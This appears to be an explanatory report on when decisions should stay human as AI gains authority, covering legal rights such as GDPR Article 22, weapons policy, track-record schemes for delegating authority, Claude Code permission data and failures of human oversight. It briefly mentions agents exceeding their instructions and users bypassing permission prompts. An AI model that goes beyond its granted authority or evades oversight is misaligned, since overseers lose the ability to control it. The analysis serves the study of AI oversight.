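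Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the possibility of judges swapping roles with the people they judge matters because of what it achieves. If AI judges could achieve the same ends another way, democratic government might need reversible roles only when the judges are human. For instance, a human judge who could never be poor might be careless about poverty, but officials could test software for that fault directly. Defenders of mercy can answer that mercy means setting a rule aside for one person, so even a tested rule for leniency would not provide it.

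The more serious difficulty is that real officials often give claimants little recognition. A caseworker with 200 files and two minutes for each does not feel the seriousness of any of them. To satisfy Susienka's argument, the office would have to keep the decision human and also give the official enough time to think about the person. It could do that for the 20 decisions a day that end somebody's income support, but probably not for 180 travel refunds. Susienka concludes only that humans should decide at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants the public to settle which ones.

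### Authority over goals

Li and colleagues defend the fourth argument, which concerns what an AI system is for. Someone must set the standard the system works towards, and Li and colleagues call the person or institution with the authority to do so the "principal". They separate the question of whether the system still meets its standard from the question of who may change that standard.

The first question often requires information from outside the system. Li and colleagues give the example of an article that cites another paper. The citation lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it would look the same if the paper did not exist, so checking it requires a search of the literature. A person or program with the right information can do this, and offices can automate much of the work once they have validated it.

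More information does not settle the second question, just as further testing cannot show how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment. Li and colleagues would let an AI system analyse the options and advise on how to weigh the two errors, while the principal keeps the power to set and revise goals. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) also reserves goal-setting for people, along with the final say over crucial choices about life, safety and social justice.

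Critics can object that the line between setting a goal and pursuing it is unstable. Suppose the benefit rules say only that a couple must claim jointly, and the system decides a thousand borderline cases about whether a claimant and a lodger are a couple. Those decisions largely settle what "couple" means, though nobody has authorised a change in the rules. If the office reserves only the written rule for humans, the system can gradually change the policy, but reserving every case that involves interpretation may leave humans with most of the difficult work.

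As a compromise, the office could have an official decide the first cases of each new kind and write down the principle for the system to follow. Susienka gives a reason for officials to keep deciding some later cases too. People who must apply a law to a particular person keep asking whether the law is a good one. If caseworkers stop ending payments themselves, nobody in the office may notice that the rule has become cruel.

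### Huq's case against a general right

Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people should not have a general legal right to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or coerces them. He considers decisions that a government makes in large numbers, with enough past data for useful predictions, such as those on welfare claims, bail and sentencing.

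He tests four possible grounds for the right:

- **Accuracy.** Human decisions are not reliably more accurate or less biased. People also put their biases into the data from which machines learn, and a machine's bias may be easier to find and correct.
- **Participation and reasons.** The state already makes many serious decisions without giving reasons, such as stopping someone in the street. A defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm.
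- **The quality of the decision.** Critics say that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals. Huq replies that people design the machines, choose the data and set the target, so the two kinds of decision differ mainly in when people are involved.
- **Wider effects.** Machine decisions may shift power in society, but he does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision.

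Huq gives an example of how preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it, went back to relying on human choices, and found far fewer defective pipes.

Huq also answers the argument from dignity. A claimant who goes before an official has a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the official may dislike her. She may find an impersonal machine less humiliating. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese's 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq on this point. Coglianese agrees with him and expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision.

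Huq proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would include due process, privacy and equality. If the benefits system wrongly counted Tomas's back pay, he would be entitled to a better system, not to a caseworker who might make more mistakes.

One reply from Huq's critics is that calibration is a property of many decisions, so a system can meet the standard across 10,000 claims and still be wrong about one claimant. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was denied housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into it. She needed someone with the authority to review her case while engineers improved the software. But this reply supports a right to human review of a disputed decision, which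 is narrower than a right to have a human decide in the first place.

Huq himself would not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, or where there is no measurable outcome to predict. Susienka could accept those limits and argue that more decisions are morally charged than Huq thinks. Huq's objection defeats a general right to a human decision, but it does not rule out a narrower list of decisions reserved for humans.

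In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly finds that the existing European right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. While Huq turns to calibration, Adam-Prassl wants the law to protect people's agency by additional or alternative means, because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough to protect it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

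Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of income support would.

Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises automated decisions.

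The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA for details about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, decided whether to offer a loan.

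According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would not have been responsible under Article 22.

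This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. The lender had formal authority over the loan, but the score largely determined the outcome. The case involved two separate companies, so it does not directly settle what happens within one office. If the reasoning carries over, an EU benefits office could not avoid Article 22 by having caseworkers sign whatever its system proposed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had set a similar limit in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Huq reports that it held that a computer-generated risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

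The EU is now revising Article 22 as part of changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the member states restored the phrase "right not to be subject" in the May 2026 negotiating text. In his view, this preserves the prohibition in principle that the court endorsed in SCHUFA.

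The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The May text includes this point only in its non-binding recitals. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a new one.

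The United Kingdom has moved further from prohibiting automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let her comment on it, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome.

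Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter limits. They require either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. A British benefits office could therefore automate Tomas's claim, which depends on his earnings, more easily than a disability claim.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Signing a letter without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement, although the government can make regulations about what does. But for most decisions, the Act now guarantees human involvement only after the decision is made, and only if the claimant asks for it.

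### Nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and dismissals

The most widely accepted example of a decision reserved for humans is the use of nuclear weapons. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed on 16 November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, so it has no means of enforcement.

In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The wording covers carrying out the order as well as giving it. Accuracy is a poor test here because nobody can run launch decisions repeatedly and count the errors. The other arguments also apply, because the public entrusts this power to one elected person and the decision could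 kill millions.

For other weapons, American policy is looser. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, so human judgement about the design and the mission can satisfy the directive.

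According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, which became a central theme of United Nations talks the next year. Governments broadly accept the aim but have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective.

In early 2026, the question of whether some decisions should stay human led to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court in March.

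Anthropic made the weapons exception mainly because of concerns about accuracy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for defence. This kind of objection can end when the technology improves. The argument from entrusted power could support either side. Someone who accepts it might say that a supplier should not limit an elected government, or that Congress should set the limit so that neither the supplier nor the Pentagon decides alone.

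California applied the idea to employment in a September 2026 law on dismissals decided by AI alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied "primarily" on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information. The second rule matters because a manager who approves whatever the software recommends can claim that the decision was not solely automated, so workers have real protection only if someone must look beyond the software's output.

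### What a signature satisfies, and whether AI may advise

Reserving a decision for a human might require little of that person, as a plan by Nevada's unemployment office shows. The office planned to have an AI tool read hearing transcripts and evidence and draft a ruling on each disputed claim, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW (2025). Under the plan, a human referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it. If she disagrees, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. She therefore has less to do and explain if she agrees.

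The four arguments give different verdicts on such a signature, and on whether the system should advise at all.

| Argument | Is a signature enough? | Does it rule out AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must be answerable | For liability, yes. For giving reasons, no | No, if the signer can check the advice and explain her decision |
| Power belongs to particular officials | Only where the law lets the official adopt someone else's conclusion | No, but she may not treat the advice as decisive |
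| A person is owed judgement by a person | No | Not in principle, but only if she still makes up her own mind |
| People must set the goals | No, if she signs a policy she has not considered | No |

If the office only needs someone to be liable, it can name the head of the scheme and drop the caseworker's signature. Signing might only make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over. If the office wants someone who can give the reasons for a decision, the caseworker needs the evidence and enough time to form her own, as Li and colleagues also require.

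The *Lavender* case shows why a decision can be invalid even when the right official signs it. The housing minister was free to consult his colleague, but he went wrong by making his colleague's objection decisive. A caseworker who always follows the system makes the same mistake. American contracting law similarly distinguishes advising from deciding, because inherently governmental functions do not normally include gathering information or giving officials advice and recommendations.

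Susienka comes closest to ruling out AI advice. She objects to giving doctors and judges strong incentives to rely on AI, and she doubts that a human signature is enough to protect the dignity of the person affected. She requires that someone take up the judgement and endorse it as their own. A judge who has studied the case could do that after reading a recommendation, but the Nevada referee, with five minutes to review a draft based on a whole hearing, probably could not. Extending Susienka's argument to a ban on advice would require showing that people who see a recommendation rarely think for themselves.

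The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop beyond the decision itself, for actions critical to "informing" the President's decision on nuclear weapons and to executing it. With only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, the President depends on whoever judges whether the warning is real. A benefits office that followed this approach would have a person, rather than software, decide which of Tomas's payslips the official sees.

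## The case for extending AI authority as its record grows

When a new caseworker joins a benefits office, a supervisor countersigns her letters for the first few weeks. If the letters are sound, the supervisor lets her grant simple claims alone and later gives her harder decisions, such as whether to end someone's payments. If she makes a serious mistake, the supervisor goes back to reading her letters. Supporters of a track-record rule would treat an AI system the same way. It would start each kind of task with little authority, gain more by doing that task well, and lose some when it fails.

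An office has to know the error rates before it can assign decisions by accuracy. Under a track-record rule, it can start without knowing them because people check the system's work while the office learns the rates. The rule also makes restrictions provisional, like the ones Dayos plans to reconsider. It is less useful to someone who would reserve a decision for humans on principle, since software with a long record is still not a person who can answer for the decision.

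The comparison with an employee is imperfect. An AI system can decide more claims in a week than a caseworker does in a year, so its record grows much faster. But the vendor can also replace the system overnight, and the office may keep using the same product name.

### Earning each tier

Bara (2026) turned the idea into the Human–AI Integration Framework (*HAIF*), a scheme for teams that use AI in their daily work. Before handing over a task, the team rates its structure (how well defined the inputs and expected output are), its verifiability (how easily someone can check the output) and the consequence of an error, each as low, medium or high. The team also rates the system's demonstrated capability, the quality it has observed from the system on this specific type of task, as unproven, emerging, established or mature.

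Together, the ratings put the task in one of four tiers. At Tier 1, a person does the work and the system helps. At Tier 2, the system produces the output and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, and Bara would start with a 20 percent sample. At Tier 4, the system works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically. A task can also be "AI-restricted", meaning the team may not use AI for it.

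| Structure / verifiability / capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high / mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High / high / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High / medium / established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium / medium / emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
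| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

The first three ratings measure much the same things as ambiguity and risk in the MIT CISR matrix. The fourth adds the system's record, and it can rise only on evidence from lower tiers. Even a model that leads every public benchmark is unproven on the office's claims until it has worked on some of them.

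Promotion from Tier 1 to Tier 2 takes at least three work cycles, the next promotion at least five, and the last at least eight. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's example, reaching the top tier takes at least 32 weeks. The error rate must also stay below a threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must have enough staff to do the new tier's checks. Demotion is immediate after a critical error or two consecutive cycles above the threshold, and any team member can trigger it without approval. Bara made promotion slower than demotion to counter the pressure to hand over too much authority too soon.

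Even when a system has a mature record, high-consequence tasks never move past Tier 2, where a person reviews everything. Under the same column, a system with no record may not do high-consequence tasks, so it cannot build a record on them. The office would have to test it on settled claims first, and Bara does not say how much such tests should count.

Nobody has tested the scheme in the field. Bara illustrates it with an invented software team of six and calls the thresholds reasoned estimates that still need calibration. The team moves its documentation work down to Tier 1 after the system's drafts need heavy revision. It also checks a larger sample of the system's unit tests after finding an error in one that nobody had checked. The example makes the rules easier to picture but is not evidence that teams following them make fewer mistakes.

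Counting cycles is also a problem because the number of cases matters much more than the number of weeks. Bara's team has the system write three pieces of interface code per cycle, so five cycles would produce only 15 pieces. A benefits system could decide 50,000 claims in the same ten weeks.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the system has the same chance p of getting each claim wrong, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of n clean claims in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. An office that sees 300 clean claims can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the general bound

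p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Thirty thousand clean claims support an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The 15 pieces of code, if all were clean, would leave open an error rate of up to 18 percent (at such small numbers the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n).

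The bound covers only mistakes that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the office's checkers notice half of all errors, 300 claims with no detected errors support only an upper bound of 2 percent on the error rate. The office must also judge the system's proposals before anyone corrects them, because if a caseworker fixes every wrong refusal before posting it, the clean record partly reflects her work.

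Independence is an equally demanding assumption, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence is justified without it. Three hundred payslips from one employer with one layout are closer to a single test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent tests. For the same reason, a good overall record can hide a weakness. The drug-safety specialists also apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 60 of the office's 30,000 clean claims involved back pay, the record is consistent with an error rate of up to 5 percent on claims like Tomas's.

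One error in n cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 30,000 claims, that is a change from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, which on its own hardly seems a reason to take authority away. But Tomas's wrong refusal may come from a fault that affects every claim with back pay, in which case the office has found one of many errors. Bara's immediate demotion makes sense as a way to hold the letters back while someone finds out whether the fault is that widespread.

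### Frequent small decisions and rare grave ones

The office from the earlier example handles 180 travel refunds a day, where a mistake costs £20, and 20 decisions to end income support, where a mistake does £2,000 worth of harm. Suppose the office will let the system act alone once it is confident that the expected harm is no more than 20 pence per decision. For refunds, that means an error rate of 1 in 100, so the system needs 300 clean cases, which take less than two days. For ending income support, it means an error rate of 1 in 10,000, so the system needs 30,000 clean cases, which would take 1,500 working days, or about six years.

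The office might reply that it can accept more risk per decision where it makes fewer decisions. It could instead allow each kind of decision the same total harm per year. Twenty pence on 45,000 refunds comes to £9,000 a year. The time the system needs is then

years of clean decisions = 3 × harm of one mistake / harm allowed per year

The number of decisions per year cancels out, because a rarer decision requires fewer clean cases but also produces them more slowly. On this more generous standard, the system could earn the right to end payments in eight months. For a decision that could cause £2 million of harm, such as freezing payments to a whole town on suspicion of fraud, it would still need 667 years.

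Engineers faced the same problem with self-driving cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per mile as the benchmark for an average human driver. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such a failure to show that it is as safe, and any change to the software during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still count as evidence.

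A fair objection is that no official has a clean record of 30,000 grave decisions either. The office trusts her on other grounds, such as her training and her answers when colleagues question her reasoning. Some statisticians try to count similar evidence when they assess software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines a car's driving record with limited prior knowledge about the system, using cautious assumptions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that for the most demanding safety targets, such prior evidence would have to be very strong. It recommends pairing the AI with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In the benefits office, an ordinary script could block any letter that ends payments to a household with children. Staff can check the script by reading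 and testing it, so they don't need years of clean cases before relying on it.

The office can also widen the system's authority in small steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers expand a car's use gradually and predict only whether the next limited stretch will be free of failures. A short failure-free stretch is easier to predict than a long one. If the office initially treats every error rate as equally likely, then after n clean decisions the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean decisions, that chance is 91 percent for the next 30 and 9 percent for the next 3,000. Small steps reduce the harm a hidden fault can do before anyone finds it, but they help little when a single mistake would be a disaster.

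### Recalculating authority at every decision

Bara's scheme changes a system's authority a few times a year. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, would recalculate it for every decision. Authority becomes a number α between 0 and 1:

final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process the organisation has validated. The organisation ignores the AI system's recommendation at α = 0 and follows it completely at α = 1.

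The calculation begins with a condition that nobody can observe directly, such as whether financial markets are calm or in trouble. In a benefits office, it might be whether the day's payroll data is sound or corrupted. The policy carries forward its previous belief, allowing for how often conditions change, and updates it with the AI system's own probabilities. Suppose the office expects a 10 percent chance of corrupted data, and the system reads the day's files and puts the chance at 70 percent. Bayes' rule gives

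(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percent. The policy then works out what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, H × (1 + D) × C. Here H measures how uncertain the belief is, D how sharply it has changed since last time, and C the loss to expect. If the office's previous belief was also 10 percent and only corrupted data causes losses, Belief-at-Risk more than triples.

Finally, the policy chooses α from a fixed set of values. It weighs the decision's expected benefit against its risk and against penalties for intervening, for departing from the reference, and for relying on the AI system while Belief-at-Risk is high. It also accounts for later periods. Authority can go up or down with each choice, with no minimum wait before an increase.

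This uses a track record less directly than it first appears, because the Bayesian part estimates the state of the world and the system's past reliability is a separate input. Much of the evidence about the world also comes from the AI system. Dixon shows that changing only the system's stated confidence score leaves α unchanged. But if the system consistently gave a high probability that the payroll data was sound, and was wrong, those probabilities could still lower Belief-at-Risk. The formula also suits quantities better than verdicts, because a fund can move 40 percent of the way towards the AI system's proposed investments, but the office must either grant or refuse Tomas's claim.

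Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI system. The table gives average annual growth.

| Simulated AI system | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

When the AI system was failing, the policy limited the largest fall in value to an average of 12.5 percent, against 34.8 percent when the system decided alone. When the system was perfect, the policy reduced growth by 2.8 percentage points a year. Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, and it scored highest in three of four settings. But the score, like the policy's own objective, penalises granting authority when risk is high. When ranked by return relative to volatility, the policy only tied with a simple rule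 based on a confidence threshold.

A replay of real market data with stored AI outputs was less encouraging. As Dixon improved the AI system's evidence from deliberately degraded to original quality, α rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return relative to volatility fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The replay was meant to check how authority responds, and Dixon does not claim to have found a good investment strategy. Still, these tests do not establish that decisions improve when authority responds as intended.

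### How people widen permissions in practice

Programmers already give AI agents more authority over time, without following a formula. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asked for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, roughly a move from approval before action to exception handling. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase in interruptions less weight, describing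 these users as not intervening much more often.

Standing permissions have since become more common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how little people used the prompts.

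People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions are probably the ones it worked well for, so the rise does not show that an average user would come to trust it as much. The number of sessions also measures the user's experience, not the agent's error rate. The user's skill seems to matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an expert's instruction led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. People still made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

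The permissions are often much broader than the record behind them. About 43 percent of command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Someone might write this rule after watching the agent run twenty harmless Python scripts, but it also allows a script that deletes their files. Approvals aren't a reliable record of good work either. Users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests, and some had surely grown tired and stopped reading them.

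These habits come mostly from software development, where people can undo many mistakes. In a wider sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The data therefore covers the frequent, minor decisions for which a record is most informative, and offers little guidance on decisions as serious as ending someone's income.

### Updates, new tasks and changed conditions

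A record describes a particular system doing a particular task under particular conditions. When the vendor updates the model, the strictest response is to restart the record. Suppose the vendor updates the model every three months, or about 60 working days. Between updates, the system would make 1,200 decisions to end payments. Even with no errors, those decisions could support an error rate no lower than 1 in 400, so the record could never support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

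Programmers using Claude Code do not seem to become cautious when a new model arrives. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the growth was smooth across model releases, and took this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it, along with better models.

The office could carry over part of the record by running the new version on old claims. The new version can get a claim wrong only if the old version was also wrong or the two disagree. If they agree on all 30,000 settled claims, the rate of disagreement on similar claims is probably below 1 in 10,000. The old version's error rate has the same bound, so the new version's error rate is at most 2 in 10,000, with at least 90 percent confidence. If they disagree on 200 claims, officials can read those 200 instead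 of all 30,000. Rerunning old claims works for a system that answers questions about a fixed file, but less well for an agent whose actions change what it sees next, because the office cannot replay the consequences of those actions.

Replaying old claims would also miss a change in how far an agent goes beyond its instructions. The office would need to test separately whether the new version stays within its authority.

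New tasks are simpler, because under Bara's rule a system with a mature record on earnings starts as unproven on housing costs. The same caution applies when an agent does familiar work in a different position. In the supply chain that Trumpler and colleagues simulated, the value of autonomy depended on a company's position, so a good record at one end would have been a poor guide to the other.

Conditions can change while the model and the task stay the same, as when a new law alters which earnings count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's old record adds to confidence in its safety in new surroundings. After 200 clean runs in the new surroundings and none in the old, the confidence that the car met its safety target was 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old surroundings raised this only to about 89.9 percent.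 Further old runs would have added very little, while new runs increased confidence much faster. Even the small gain from the old runs relied on an assumption linking the two settings, and in this example difficult situations were less common in the new one. After a change in the law, the benefits office would therefore do better to have caseworkers review the first few hundred claims under the new rules than to rely on 30,000 decided under the old ones.

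## Whether a human with the final say improves decisions

Caseworkers who review the first few hundred claims under a new law protect claimants only if they notice the AI system's mistakes. Arrangements where the AI system recommends a decision or needs approval before acting depend on the same ability every day, as do laws that require a person to make the final decision. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide this oversight.

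In his view, the policies also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks it. A check that does not work only makes a bad system look acceptable and helps the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the damage. Suppose the benefits office learns before launch that its system mishandles back pay. The office would probably send the system back to the vendor if it were going to decide alone. But if a caseworker signs each letter, the office may launch it anyway, assuming that she will catch the mistakes.

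Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. The agency must first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the kind of decision involved, and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency may proceed only with democratic approval.

The benefits office could run a trial to find out whether its caseworkers improve decisions. It could give them 500 settled claims to review at their normal pace, 50 with a wrong proposal attached and 450 with a correct one, and count how many wrong proposals they correct and how many correct ones they change to wrong ones. If they corrected only ten of the 50, the office could not present the caseworkers as a safeguard.

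A critic could reply that offices without AI never had to pass such a test. If caseworkers working alone get 8 percent of claims wrong and a system would reduce this to 5 percent, more claims are decided wrongly while the public review takes place. Green's proposal is easier to defend where nobody knows whether the new process would be better.

Some of the obstacles are practical. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging such bans. AI can also add to the workload, because it produces more for people to review. The column in The Straits Times cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI greatly increased productivity, but staff burned out and made weaker decisions.

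### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that institutions make about human oversight, and gives an example of how each can fail.

| False assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in Britain's health service failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
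| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a program's rating of a suspect's risk of reoffending |
| The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020 |
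| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes |
| The person has a workable way to override the system | Polish employment advisers had heavy workloads, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation |
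| A person can make up for a faulty system | Many cancer doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's recommendations |
| The person knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in how to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| The person is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
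| The person has the right intentions | Australian officials processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common failures are. Several involve cars or aircraft, where a person has only seconds to act. The Polish and Australian cases are more like the benefits office.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and issued debt notices where the two did not match. According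 to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but management wanted speed. More training might have helped the Polish advisers but would have done little for the Australian staff.

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises institutions to presume that the decisions are automated and to treat the system as if it were acting alone. The benefits office would then need safeguards that protect Tomas even if his caseworker signs without reading.

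The caseworker needs protection too. Elish wrote that a person can end up in the "moral crumple zone" "accidentally or intentionally". One office might require the caseworker's signature as a sincere precaution, then let the workload grow until nobody can read the files. Another might require it so that there is someone to blame. In both cases, responsibility shifts from the people who could repair the system to the caseworker. This is especially likely when she must approve an action beforehand, because the office then has a record of her consent to a letter that the system wrote and sent.

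### Better than what?

A collection of failures cannot show whether the final human decision helps or hurts on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, so the results mostly concern recommendation or something close to it.

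The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative number means the person and the AI system did worse together.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Tasks | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
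| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone | Where people beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two alone | Where AI beats people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

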